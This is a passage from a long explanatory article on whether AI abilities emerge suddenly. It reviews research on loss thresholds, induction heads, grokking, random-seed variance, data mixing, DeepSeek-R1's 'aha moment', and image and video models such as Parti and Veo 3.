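If the argument is right, the logarithm of accuracy should improve as smoothly as the loss does, so plotting it is a reasonable check. A steady climb would help a forecaster even though the graph hides the size of the last increase in accuracy. Another criticism in the survey is that Schaeffer and colleagues judged only by eye that their formula matched the data, without error bounds or a statistical test, though a test on four model sizes could not have settled much.

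The third objection is that the BIG-bench analysis set too high a bar for calling a curve emergent. According to the survey, it required a breakthroughness score above 100. The survey gives the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The steps between them are 5, 10 and 70 points, and the median of the squared steps is 100, so:

score = (90 − 5) / √100 = 8.5

Most people would call the rise from 20% to 90% a jump, but its score of 8.5 is far below 100. The survey suggests that scores between 20 and 100 might also count, but its own example would still fail. Since percentages can't differ by more than 100 points, a curve can score above 100 only if its median step is smaller than one point. The formula therefore favours curves that are almost flat except for one leap. This weakens the finding that few metrics produce jumps. It doesn't affect the 92% figure, which came from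 Wei's list, or the experiment with GPT-3.

### Thresholds in loss instead of model size

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) was the most substantial reply. The researchers, from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, trained their own models and plotted test scores against the models' average loss on their training text instead of against their size. Size had become a poor guide to performance. For example, Meta's LLaMA with 13 billion parameters, trained on more and better-filtered text, outperformed the much larger GPT-3 on MMLU.

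The researchers trained three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each. All three had the same basic design, split text into tokens the same way and learned from the same mixture of English and Chinese text. The researchers saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens and tested each copy on 12 datasets, six in each language. The datasets covered factual questions, common sense, reading comprehension, working out what a pronoun refers to, exams and maths word problems.

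Models with the same loss got about the same scores, regardless of size. A 1.5-billion-parameter model late in training performed much like a 6-billion-parameter model that had reached the same loss earlier. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models from scratch, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 to 500 billion tokens. These models' scores mostly followed the same curves.

On eight of the datasets, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, they stayed at the level of guessing until loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. These four were MMLU, the Chinese exam C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Du and colleagues suggest that these four were harder. The question format can't be the whole explanation, because the reading test RACE also used multiple-choice questions with worked examples, and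 scores on it improved from the start.

A loss of 2.2 corresponds to a perplexity of about 9. In the 2022 study of training trajectories, scores on BIG-bench's breakthrough tasks started to rise at a perplexity of 8. The two values may be close by coincidence, since loss depends on the training text and on how a model splits it into tokens. For the same reason, nobody can use 2.2 as a threshold for other companies' models.

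Du and colleagues then checked whether the flat stretch came from all-or-nothing marking. For MMLU and C-Eval, they plotted the probability of the right option and the Brier score alongside accuracy. The probability of the right option also stayed flat until the threshold and then rose. The Brier score started to improve earlier, but they argue that this did not reflect any ability to answer the questions.

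Their reason is easiest to see with two models whose answers don't depend on the question. One gives each of the four options a probability of 25%, so its Brier score is 0.75. The other always gives option A a probability of 100%, so its Brier score averages 1.5 if each option is correct equally often. Replacing the second model with the first would halve the Brier score, even though neither can tell which answer is correct. Only a score below 0.75 is evidence of knowledge, and the models fell below that level only after their loss passed the threshold.

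This is a serious problem for one of the original tests. Du and colleagues re-examined the graph on which LaMDA's jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which covers four tasks with two, two, four and five options. They suspected that Schaeffer and colleagues had divided each Brier score by the number of options, because some of the plotted values would otherwise be implausibly low. If so, guessing would score 0.25, 0.25, 0.1875 and 0.16, and only the largest LaMDA model did better. The smooth curve would then mostly show small models becoming less overconfident in their guesses. This reading depends on their being right about the scale, but it agrees with the 2022 finding by Wei's group that loss on right and wrong options improved together before accuracy rose.

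On the basis of these results, Du and colleagues proposed a new definition: an ability is emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. To connect this with size, they used a scaling law for models trained on a fixed amount of text:

loss = E + (N₀ / N)^a

E is the loss that would remain however large the model became, and N₀ and a are constants. If an ability needs a loss of η or less, the smallest model that can have it has this many parameters:

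N = N₀ / (η − E)^(1/a)

Training a model of a given size on more text lowers its loss, so a smaller model can reach the threshold. This would help explain why the parameter counts in the 2022 list varied so much, as they did for Chinchilla and Gopher on MMLU.

The experiment is strong evidence that some tests have a stretch of no progress that better scoring doesn't remove, but it is weaker evidence of a sudden leap. The paper reports that performance "gradually climbs" once loss passes 2.2, so the curve bends at that point. Someone who forecast performance by extending the flat part would miss the rise, but the bend does not mean that one model has an ability that a slightly worse model completely lacks.

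The check with continuous metrics also covered only the two exams. The GSM8K results still relied on exact match, and solving those problems requires a chain of correct steps, as in the *p*^*k* formula. Most of the points on the curves come from copies of three models saved during training, so the evidence is at least as much about progress within a training run as about differences between model sizes. Repeating the experiment would take a lot of computing power, since training the largest model took 20 days on 2,048 processors. LLaMA and Pythia, a series of open models from EleutherAI, followed the same general relationship between loss and scores. But neither could confirm the thresholds, because Pythia never beat chance on MMLU or GSM8K and Meta had not released LLaMA's intermediate copies.

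Other results conflict. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes an experiment by Gu and colleagues (2025), who mixed invented biographies into web text. Models learned almost nothing from the biographies until either the model's size or the biographies' share of the text passed a critical value. The change was also sharp when measured by loss, which contradicts the assumption that loss on a particular kind of text always falls smoothly. But Sun and Wang (2025) examined two collections of 1,186 and 4,569 models on twelve benchmarks and found no sharp transitions, though pooling so many model designs could easily blur a threshold that comes at a different size in each.

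Zhao and colleagues found that models trained from different random seeds still fell into separate groups of successes and failures, even when scored with a continuous metric. The preprint *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures during training, even though the loss curve was smooth. *Agentic Large Language Models*, the 2026 textbook by van Duijn and colleagues, still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

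### What the critics found later

Schaeffer returned to multiple-choice tests with different co-authors and revised part of the original argument in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024). They used five model families and twelve benchmarks. For each question, they measured how closely a model's result followed the computing used to train it, at each step from the raw probabilities to the final score.

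Their detailed example is the harder half of the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, a set of science questions unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles. The logarithm of the probability of the right answer had a correlation with computing above 0.75 on about 90% of the questions. Comparing the right answer with the other options reduced that share to about 40%. Converting the result to a Brier score made little further difference, and converting it to accuracy lowered the correlations again.

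Most of the predictability was therefore lost before any all-or-nothing marking. Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 2% and the only wrong option 1%, with the rest spread over words that aren't options. The right option has 67% of the probability given to the two options. If a larger model gives them 4% and 5%, the right option is twice as likely as before, but its share falls to 44% and the model gets the question wrong. Forecasting the score therefore also requires predicting how the probabilities of the wrong options change.

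In 2023, switching to the Brier score had removed the jumps on multiple-choice tests. The later paper concludes that using the Brier score is not enough to make scores predictable. This agrees with Du and colleagues' point that the probabilities on wrong options matter, though it doesn't settle whether the thresholds they found are real. It also supports the broader suspicion of test scores, because a quantity that improves quite regularly with computing power can still lead to an erratic result.

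The critics' case has become stronger for written answers. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) tested Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters on 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 from a harder maths competition set. They let the models try each problem many times and estimated the chance that at least one of up to 10,000 attempts would succeed. The estimated success rates on GSM8K rose fairly smoothly as training compute increased roughly 100,000-fold.

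Du and colleagues reported that these same models never beat chance on GSM8K. Both results can be true, because a model that solves a problem once in several thousand attempts will score about zero when it gets one attempt at each problem. Allowing enough attempts shows that at least part of the flat stretch is slow progress. Lucky guesses at the final number could explain some of the rare successes, though it is less clear why luck would improve so regularly with training.

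Although scores improved smoothly, results from very small models still could not be used to forecast those of much larger ones. To reliably predict the success rate of the Pythia model trained with the most computing, Schaeffer and colleagues needed results from models trained with at least about a hundredth as much. The curves they fitted to models below that level were too unstable.

### Ratings of creativity and empathy

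Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a sudden rise in an exact-match score is not, by itself, evidence of a sudden change in the model. A convincing case also needs a graded measure of the same answers and a baseline for guessing. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a book on deep learning theory, Zhao (2026) recommends further checks, including using different prompts and graphing easy and hard questions separately. Separate graphs help because averages can hide progress. If three models score 80%, 70% and 70% on the easy half of a test and 20%, 30% and 50% on the hard half, their overall scores are 50%, 50% and 60%. The overall score rises only at the third model, although the score on the hard half improved with each model.

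Most studies of creativity and empathy used ratings from 1 to 5, which give partial credit. The *p*^*k* formula therefore can't explain why raters preferred GPT-4's uses for everyday objects to GPT-3.5's. But applying a cutoff to the ratings can reintroduce the threshold, as it did with the tenfold gap in empathy between ChatGPT and the physicians.

Percentiles can have a similar effect. If people's scores follow a bell curve, a model that rises from the average to half a standard deviation above it moves from the 50th percentile to the 69th. If it starts two standard deviations above the average, the same improvement moves it only from about the 98th percentile to the 99th. Because most people score near the average, a model passing through that range will seem to overtake people quickly, even if its scores are rising at a constant rate. This could exaggerate the change from GPT-3.5, which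 scored below the human average on the word-list test of divergent thinking, to GPT-4, which scored above it.

Readers may also have thresholds. Schaeffer and colleagues write that they know of no study measuring whether human judgement works this way, but it seems plausible for emotional writing, where one tactless sentence can spoil a letter of condolence. If all five sentences of a letter have to sound right, and each does so with probability *p*, the letter succeeds with probability *p*⁵. A reader could then experience a real jump, finding one model's letters hollow and a slightly better model's letters moving, even though the writing had improved gradually and no researcher had chosen a harsh metric.

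Researchers could test this by collecting letters from models that differ only in size. Some people would rate each sentence, and others would say whether the whole letter moved them. If the sentence ratings jumped at one size, the readers' thresholds could not be the whole explanation.

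## 2022 to 2026: abrupt learning inside training runs

The dispute over scoring mostly concerned finished models of different sizes. Researchers could also compare copies of one model saved during training and look for the part of the network that changed when a skill appeared. Two findings from 2022 became the standard examples of abrupt learning, one in language models and the other in tiny networks that learn arithmetic.

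### Induction heads

Most large language models are transformers, a type of network that contains many attention heads. At each token, an attention head takes information from earlier tokens, weighting some more heavily than others. These weights are its attention pattern.

Suppose a story mentions "Ilse Brandt" once and later repeats "Ilse". A model can predict "Brandt" by finding the earlier "Ilse" and copying the token that followed it. This takes two attention heads. One in an early layer records at each position which token came just before. The other, called an induction head, is in a later layer. It finds the position where that record is "Ilse" and copies the token there. The method works even for names that never appeared in the training text, so it is a simple form of in-context learning.

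Catherine Olsson and colleagues (2022) found that induction heads form in a short window of training. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on what happens inside neural networks, put that window at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens in the models Olsson's team studied. The team measured in-context learning like this:

in-context learning score = loss at the 500th token − loss at the 50th token

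If the two losses are 2.6 and 3.0, the score is −0.4, so the extra context made prediction easier. The score improved sharply as the heads formed, while the overall loss curve showed only a small bump. Loss is a continuous measure, so all-or-nothing marking can't have caused the sharp improvement.

The timing alone doesn't prove that the heads caused the improvement, so Olsson's team built the first head's function into the network's design, which meant the copying method needed only one layer. Single-layer models then developed in-context learning, which they otherwise never did, and deeper models developed it earlier. This is good evidence that the copying method caused the improvement.

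The change was sudden only relative to the length of a training run, since 2.5 billion tokens is more than most people read in a lifetime. The individual parts may also change slowly. Barez and colleagues describe controlled experiments by Singh and colleagues (2024) in which many attention heads gradually began to copy, and their combined effect produced the sharp overall change.

### Grokking

Alethea Power and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock, so that 9 + 5 = 2. Each network was trained on some pairs of numbers and tested on others. It soon got all the training pairs right but stayed near chance on the new ones. After much more training on the same pairs, its accuracy on the new ones rose sharply. The team called this grokking.

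Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) worked out how one of these networks added numbers. It had learned to use trigonometry, in effect turning each number into an angle and adding the angles. They could then measure how much of this method was present in each saved copy of the network. The method had developed gradually throughout the long stretch of poor scores, while the network still relied on memorised answers. Scores on new pairs jumped only when the general method became dominant and further training removed the memorised answers.

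The network ends up using the general method because it can produce the same answers with smaller weights, and the training penalises large weights. According to Barez and colleagues, this explanation also correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned the general method goes back to memorising.

Grokking shows that performance can change abruptly while the mechanism behind it develops gradually. It is much weaker evidence about chatbots, because the networks in grokking experiments see a small set of examples over and over, whereas a language model sees much of its enormous and varied training text only once or a few times. Barez and colleagues report that no study has shown the quantitative results carry over to large-scale training.

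### How small jumps add up to a smooth curve

A model's average loss falls smoothly, even though skills such as copying may arrive suddenly. Eric Michaud and colleagues (2023) proposed that this happens because models learn a great many separate skills, each possibly in one step, and each skill matters for only a small share of the text.

Suppose a skill helps with one token in 10,000, and learning it cuts the loss on those tokens from 5 to 1. The average loss then falls by only 0.0004, too little to see on an ordinary graph. Common skills lower the average more and tend to be learned first. Thousands of these small, sudden drops at different times can add up to a curve that looks smooth.

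More detailed measurements support this account. Barez and colleagues describe a study by Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), who grouped examples by how the model's loss on them changed during training. Some groups corresponded to concepts that the model learned abruptly, without any unusual change in the overall loss. Chang and colleagues (2024) tracked the loss on one million tokens of unseen text through five training runs. The loss on some tokens changed suddenly, at similar points in different runs.

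Michaud's account also suggests that broad abilities should improve gradually. Continuing a numbered list may depend on a single skill that a model learns in one step, but writing a good story depends on plot, dialogue, word choice and much else. If these develop at different times, the stories should get better little by little, unless a single missing skill was holding back all the others.

### Hundreds of runs at each size

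Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of models at each size instead of the usual one, changing only the random seed. They compared finished models, so their results are about jumps between model sizes, but the results also show how much can depend on chance during training.

They trained small transformers from scratch on two tasks. In one, models practised adding numbers with up to 35 digits and then had to add numbers with 40. In the other, models practised counting in sequences of up to 30 and then had to handle sequences of 60. They used 200 random seeds for each model size for addition and 250 for counting.

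At many sizes, the models' scores on the longer problems fell into two clusters, one high and one low. The scaling curves for some seeds jumped suddenly while others rose steadily, although the data and training settings were identical.

In this invented example, successful runs score 80%, failed runs score 0%, and the chance of success rises steadily with size.

| Parameters | Chance of success | Average of many runs | Laboratory A's only run | Laboratory B's only run |
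|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 million | 25% | 20% | 0% | 80% |
| 4 million | 50% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| 8 million | 75% | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| 16 million | 90% | 72% | 80% | 80% |

Laboratory A would report that the ability emerges between 4 and 8 million parameters. Laboratory B would see the score rise, collapse and recover. With these numbers, about 61% of laboratories would see a single clean jump, but they would disagree about where it was, and the average of many runs has no such jump.

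Zhao and colleagues found much the same pattern on the addition task. The most common score jumped at a certain size, while the share of runs scoring above 20% and the average score of those runs both rose mostly gradually.

They also found a real threshold at a smaller size, three layers or two attention heads per layer, where a separate cluster of highly successful runs suddenly appeared. They interpret this size as the minimum capacity for the task. Most runs at that size still failed, so someone who trained only one network at each size would probably have put the threshold too high.

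The researchers also scored each answer by the highest loss on any of its tokens, which changes smoothly as the model's probabilities change. The two clusters remained, so all-or-nothing marking did not create them.

The counting task may help explain why scores can fall as models grow and then rise again, a pattern Wei had raised against the scoring argument. Average accuracy followed this pattern as the networks became wider, but the successful runs kept improving. The average fell because fewer runs succeeded at intermediate widths.

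### The same test with Qwen models

Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues started with two of Alibaba's existing Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random values, then continued training on a mixture of news articles and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They did this 80 times per setting, though the paper's appendix gives 20 for the larger model's different mixtures.

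When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most of the smaller models scored close to 0%. At 10%, the scores formed two clusters, one still near 0% and the other at 25% or higher. Above 20%, all 80 models scored around 25% or better. The larger model consistently reached that level with only 10%. The clusters also appeared in the loss, and a statistical test found that the smaller model's 10% results were very unlikely to have come from a distribution with a single peak.

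Random guessing earns 25% on MMLU, so a model that scores close to 0% is failing to give valid answers, for example by writing prose where the test asks for a letter. The jump therefore came mainly from learning the answer format, although models that scored above 25% had also recovered some knowledge. A user would notice the difference, but it is not a sudden gain in knowledge of law or medicine.

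Every run also began with the same trained lower layers, so the experiment can't show how much complete training runs would differ.

A grammar experiment shows more clearly that models can learn different things from the same text. Zhao and colleagues trained small models to turn statements into questions, using 80 seeds per setting. One test sentence was "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". A model that moves the first auxiliary verb to the front produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?", while one that follows English grammar produces "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?"

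The practice questions fitted both rules, so models could learn either. Most six-layer models got every test question right, and some got every one wrong. Scores for the three-layer models clustered around 70%, which suggests that they applied neither rule consistently.

### Learning where to look

These experiments don't show what changes inside a network when it begins to succeed. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in open Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. They had ten training runs at each size, with 154 saved copies of the model from each run.

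Each task consisted of a single prompt. One prompt contained a string of digits followed by the same string without its last digit, which the model had to supply. In the others, the model had to complete a repeated word, continue a numbered list, or finish a sentence about John giving something to someone with "Mary" rather than "John". A model solved a task if it assigned the highest probability to the correct next token.

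All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million solved the digit task by the end of training, but some smaller models never did. The ability appeared at different times in different runs, but on average earlier in larger models. The probability of the right token stayed very low, then jumped between one saved copy of the model and the next. Because probability is a continuous measure, the scoring method can't explain the jump.

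The researchers suspected that the models had suddenly learned which earlier tokens to attend to. To test this, they took the first copy that solved a task and the copy saved just before it. They gave both the same prompt, then transferred attention patterns from the successful copy to the earlier one, one head at a time. This showed which patterns most raised the probability of the right answer.

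They then transferred the patterns of up to 16 of those heads together. With nothing else changed, the earlier copy recovered most of the improvement. The rest of the network could already use the information once the heads attended to the right tokens. For the digit task, one head had learned to attend to the previous token and another to the token to copy, as in Olsson's account of induction heads.

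Baherwani and colleagues tested the idea further on an artificial task. Each digit of the output depended on three of the 16 digits in the input, and the network had to learn which three. It learned the outputs in sudden steps, with long periods of little progress in between. When the researchers pushed its attention towards the right digits from the start, it learned the whole task smoothly and almost at once. This supports their view that progress stalls because the model has not yet learned which parts of the input to attend to.

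The evidence about language models is narrower. Solving one prompt doesn't show that a model has a general ability, and the researchers found that a model could learn to solve different prompts for the same task at different times. A test with hundreds of prompts might show a gradual rise. For most of training, copies of the model were saved 1,000 steps apart, so a change that looks instantaneous on the graph could have taken hundreds of steps. Transferring attention patterns made the ability appear only one saved copy earlier, which doesn't show that the same patterns would have worked much earlier in training.

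All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, and the tasks were simple. The researchers leave open whether larger models develop more sophisticated abilities in this way. The role of chance may also vary between abilities. Barez and colleagues cite van der Wal and colleagues (2025), who found that abilities generally appear at similar stages in different training runs, though a few runs differ substantially.

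### Facts that a small model never learns

Besides chance and attention, the mixture of training text can produce a threshold. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) showed this with invented biographies, each giving a person's birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer. The researchers mixed the biographies with web text and trained models of different sizes on the result. As in Zhao's experiments, the jumps appeared when comparing finished models.

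Models with 70 million parameters recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 25% of the text or less, and began to improve only above 30%. Models with 410 million parameters, trained on four times as many biographies, stayed near zero at 30% and reached 80% accuracy at 40%.

More training barely helped below the threshold. At a share of 20%, the researchers trained a 70-million-parameter model for 16 times as long, so that it saw each biography about 3,000 times, but its accuracy remained near zero.

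Gu and colleagues explain this by the limited space a model has for storing information. A model lowers its average loss most by storing whatever is most useful for prediction. In a small model, common patterns in web text are a better use of that space than details about one person. A larger model has room left after storing the most useful web patterns, and the next ones improve prediction less. Above some size, the biographies become the better use of the remaining space, and the model starts to store them.

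If loss on web text follows a scaling law with exponent α, the threshold is:

minimum model size ∝ (1 / (*r* × *p*))^(1/(α + 1))

Here *r* is the share of the training text made up of biographies, and *p* is how often a given fact appears in them. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Rarer facts need larger models. By the same theory, the lowest frequency at which a model can learn a fact should fall as the model grows, with an exponent of α + 1.

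The researchers tested this with 10,000 biographies that appeared at different frequencies. The theory predicted an exponent of 1.283, and they measured 1.152. With the measured exponent, doubling a model's size would let it learn facts less than half as common as the rarest it could learn before.

The explanation also led the researchers to try discarding some of the biographies, which makes each remaining one appear more often and can lift it above the threshold. A 410-million-parameter model that had recalled almost nothing reached about 40% accuracy when they kept 56% of the biographies, but accuracy was near zero when they kept 62.5%.

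This is strong evidence that gradual changes in size or data can suddenly change what a model knows, especially since the jumps also appeared in the loss. But the biographies were unusually uniform. Gu and colleagues point out that real collections contain facts of varying difficulty, each of which may have its own threshold, so knowledge of a whole subject could still improve gradually. They found a similar threshold for calculating the slope of a line, but did not test more complex reasoning.

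### DeepSeek's "aha moment"

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described what looked like a sudden insight during the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a forerunner of its reasoning model R1. The company had started with a base model that had not been instruction-tuned and trained it with reinforcement learning, mainly by rewarding correct final answers.

DeepSeek's paper, *DeepSeek-R1*, shows an intermediate version of the model stopping partway through an algebra problem, writing that it had reached an "aha moment", and starting to recheck its steps. DeepSeek presented this as a sign that the model had learned to reconsider its approach without being taught to.

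Zichen Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found that the base model already wrote passages reflecting on its answers before any reinforcement learning, so this behaviour did not first appear at the "aha moment". They also found that the training method favoured longer wrong answers over shorter wrong ones. The growing length of the model's solutions was therefore not in itself evidence of more careful thought.

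The training raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition, from 15.6% to 71.0%, but the published curve shows the improvement spread over thousands of training steps. Reinforcement learning most likely made an existing behaviour more common and more useful. The phrase "aha moment" adds little evidence of a sudden change, since a model can learn from human writing what people say when they notice a mistake.

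### The demand for a mechanism

Krakauer and colleagues call an ability emergent only if a reorganisation inside the network makes a simpler description possible, so a sudden change or an impressive result is not enough. Engineers can use quantities such as pressure and mass to predict how water flows, without following every molecule. A comparable description of a language model would explain an ability without referring to millions of separate weights.

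They list five signs of such a change, and expect at least some of them to be present:

- adding more parts produces a new internal organisation
- the system changes rapidly, as water does when it freezes
- the system uses a compressed representation of its data
- it develops a small set of building blocks for describing many cases
- what it learned from one task helps it solve different ones.

A rapid change is only one sign of emergence, and not a necessary one. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of a program that fails until someone writes its last control loop. Its performance then jumps, but nothing has emerged. They are especially cautious about language models because training adjusts every parameter to fit an enormous amount of human writing. If the text effectively programs a skill into the network, they see little reason to call the skill emergent.

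Krakauer and colleagues' candidates for emergence include a study in which a model's loss dropped sharply as it developed a new internal structure for syntax. Another candidate is OthelloGPT, a network trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello, which developed an internal representation of the board. But later work suggested that this representation might be a large collection of rules of thumb, and the evidence that the network used it to predict moves was weak. Krakauer and colleagues conclude that the evidence for emergence in language models is still incomplete.

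Grokking comes closer to their standard than the other cases in this section. Nanda's team described the network's method in terms of angles, and that short description explains how it solves sums it has never seen. It used a few building blocks instead of a long list of answers. But the network was tiny and could do only one kind of arithmetic.

Induction heads are the best example of abrupt learning in actual language models. Two attention heads working together explain how a model copies a pattern, and the method works even on unfamiliar names. Changing the network's design also changed when the ability appeared. But induction heads don't explain all in-context learning. Barez and colleagues report that other heads, some of which start out as induction heads, later become more important for learning from examples in a prompt.

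The attention patterns that Baherwani and colleagues transferred meet part of the standard, because they caused the models to succeed. But the description is not yet very compact, since it can involve 16 heads for a single prompt, and different prompts for the same task share only some of them.

The other results fall further short. Zhao and colleagues showed that models end up in separate groups but did not identify the mechanisms that separate them. Storing thousands of unrelated biographies is almost the opposite of finding a simpler description. DeepSeek's "aha moment" was a passage of text, with no evidence of a change inside the network at that point.

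The studies of creativity, analogy and theory of mind don't meet the standard either, because they examined only the models' answers. The emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 come closer, because each is a compact description and steering with it changes what the model does. But Anthropic's researchers did not follow the vectors through training at several model sizes, so their work doesn't show whether the vectors formed suddenly. A vector for sadness also doesn't explain how a model chooses the words of a consoling letter.

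## 2022 to 2026: sudden gains in image and video models

Schaeffer and colleagues had to choose harsh metrics to create jumps in networks that process images. But Google researchers had already reported a jump that seemed to occur naturally in 2022. Their image generator came in four sizes, and only the largest could put the right words on a sign.

### How the models handle pictures

Some image generators work almost exactly like language models. *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes one of these, Google's Parti. A separate network turns each training picture into a grid of 1,024 visual tokens, chosen from a vocabulary of 8,192. Given a description, Parti predicts the visual tokens one after another, and the separate network converts them into a picture.

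Diffusion models, the other common kind, learn to remove random noise from pictures. To make a new picture, they start with pure noise and clean it up step by step, guided by the description.

Models that answer questions about pictures usually convert each picture into vectors, which a language model processes along with the words. They can therefore use abilities learned from text. To say whether the fruit in a photo tastes sour, a model needs the photo only to recognise a lemon, since it can learn from text that lemons are sour. Asking the same question without the picture is a simple way to separate what a model learned from text from what it gets from the picture.

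OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) allows a similar comparison, with scores on 34 exams and other tests for GPT-4 with and without vision. The scores were identical on 25 of them. GPT-4 scored higher with vision on seven and lower on two. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since one of the seven was the verbal part of the GRE, a graduate admissions exam, which tests reading and vocabulary. Most of the exams rely mainly on text, so the scores are weak evidence of how well GPT-4 could interpret images, but they do show that its famous exam results owed little to vision.

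### Legible text in Parti's pictures

Yu and colleagues trained Parti at four sizes on the same mixture of data. They measured picture quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of 30,000 generated pictures with those of real photographs. A lower score means a closer match.

| Parameters | FID | Improvement per tenfold increase in size |
|---|---|---|
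| 350 million | 14.10 | – |
| 750 million | 10.71 | 10.2 |
| 3 billion | 8.10 | 4.3 |
| 20 billion | 7.23 | 1.1 |

The last column, calculated from the other two, shows that the gains were shrinking by the time the model reached 20 billion parameters. Yet legible text first appeared at that size. One prompt was for a kangaroo in an orange hoodie and blue sunglasses in front of the Sydney Opera House, with a sign reading "Welcome Friends!" Only the largest model spelled the sign correctly. It alone also drew a recognisable Porsche 356, while the 3-billion-parameter model drew a clean-looking but made-up sports car.

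FID could easily miss such changes, because it doesn't measure whether a picture matches its description. Human judges did notice a modest difference. On about 1,600 varied prompts, they said the largest model matched the description better than the 3-billion-parameter model 62.7% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. Its advantage was especially clear on prompts that called for writing and symbols.

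Spelling is also an all-or-nothing test, so the formula from the scoring dispute applies. A model that draws each of the 14 letters in "Welcome Friends" correctly 80% of the time would get the whole phrase right about 4% of the time (0.8¹⁴). At 95% per letter, it would get the phrase right about 49% of the time. Yu and colleagues did not report how many letters each model got right, so this explanation is untested.

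They also had each model make 16 pictures per prompt and showed the one that another network ranked highest. A model that spelled the sign correctly in one picture out of ten would produce at least one correct picture in 81% of batches of 16, so a single good example doesn't show that the model usually spelled the sign correctly.

This is still the best comparison of scale among the well-known claims about images, since all four models used the same data, visual tokens and ranking network. One difference is that the largest model's text-reading part had extra training beforehand, but this had helped the 3-billion-parameter model only slightly. There was also no model between 3 and 20 billion parameters, so legible text could have appeared gradually between those sizes.

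### GPT-4 and the joke about the cable

In the best-known demonstration of GPT-4's vision, OpenAI gave it a three-panel picture of a phone with a bulky VGA connector, once common on computer monitors, plugged into its charging port. GPT-4 described each panel and explained that the humour came from the absurdity of plugging a large, outdated connector into a small, modern port.

The prompt was only a question about what was funny in the image, so GPT-4 could not have guessed the connector from it. GPT-4 must have recognised the connector in the picture, unless it remembered the joke from its training data. That is possible because the picture came from Reddit. The knowledge that VGA connectors are outdated, and that such mismatches are funny, could have come from text. OpenAI published no success rate for jokes like this, and there was no earlier score for comparison because GPT-3.5 did not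 accept images.

A test based on The New Yorker's cartoon caption contest is a better measure of how well models handled visual humour. *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (2022) asked models and people to pick which of five captions was written for a cartoon. The best model working from the picture chose correctly 62% of the time, compared with 94% for people. A later version of the paper added GPT-4, which had to explain why winning captions were funny. It received written descriptions of the cartoons, so its ability to interpret images did not affect the result, but judges still preferred explanations written by people more than two-thirds of the time.

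In 2025 *Humor in Pixels* tested newer models on 2,800 online comics and found that they still struggled, especially with jokes that depended on combining pictures and words. So GPT-4's explanation of the cable joke showed that a model could sometimes explain a visual joke, but not that GPT-4 had acquired a general sense of humour in early 2023.

### Veo 3's untrained tasks

Two years later, researchers at Google DeepMind made a much broader claim about Veo 3, a model that generates eight-second videos. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025), they gave it a starting picture and an instruction for each of 62 tasks, most of which it wasn't trained to do. They made 12 videos per task and judged for themselves which ones succeeded.

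The results varied widely. Veo 3 sharpened a blurred picture in all 12 videos and completed a small sudoku in 8. It led a mouse through a maze to some cheese in 2, and popped numbered bubbles in the right order in 1. When asked to show someone getting a walnut out of an aquarium, it showed the person using a tool in 11 videos, but the tool passed through the glass in 10 of them. Wiedemer and colleagues treat any success rate above zero as a sign that the model has the ability. This generous rule is better suited to finding new abilities than to judging whether anyone could rely on them.

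They also compared Veo 3 with its predecessor, Veo 2, on seven tasks with more systematic scoring. Given ten attempts at each 5×5 maze, Veo 3 solved 78% of the mazes at least once and Veo 2 solved 14%. If every maze were equally hard and the attempts independent, Veo 3 would succeed on about 14% of single attempts and Veo 2 on about 1.5%. The improvement is large by either measure, but at that rate a user who asked Veo 3 once would still usually get a wrong answer.

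Allowing ten attempts can make guessing look like skill. In another task, the model had to line up all the animals in a picture, and the researchers checked whether it showed the right number, from one to nine. Veo 3 scored up to 93%, while Veo 2 was around chance. But the chance of guessing one number out of nine at least once in ten attempts is:

1 − (8/9)¹⁰ ≈ 0.69

The real gap is therefore between 69% and 93%. On visual analogies, both models scored below chance when the answer required reflecting or rotating a shape.

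Veo 2 and Veo 3 came out within about half a year of each other, but they are successive products, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of scale. Veo 3's abilities also can't all be credited to video training, because the system uses a language model to rewrite the user's instructions before generating anything. Wiedemer and colleagues think the language model probably solved the sudoku. They found that another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, could not reliably solve the mazes from the picture alone, which makes it more likely that the video model helped solve them. Rewording the prompt also changed the success rate by as much as 64 percentage points on a task that involved completing symmetrical patterns.

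### Why a small blue triangle appears late

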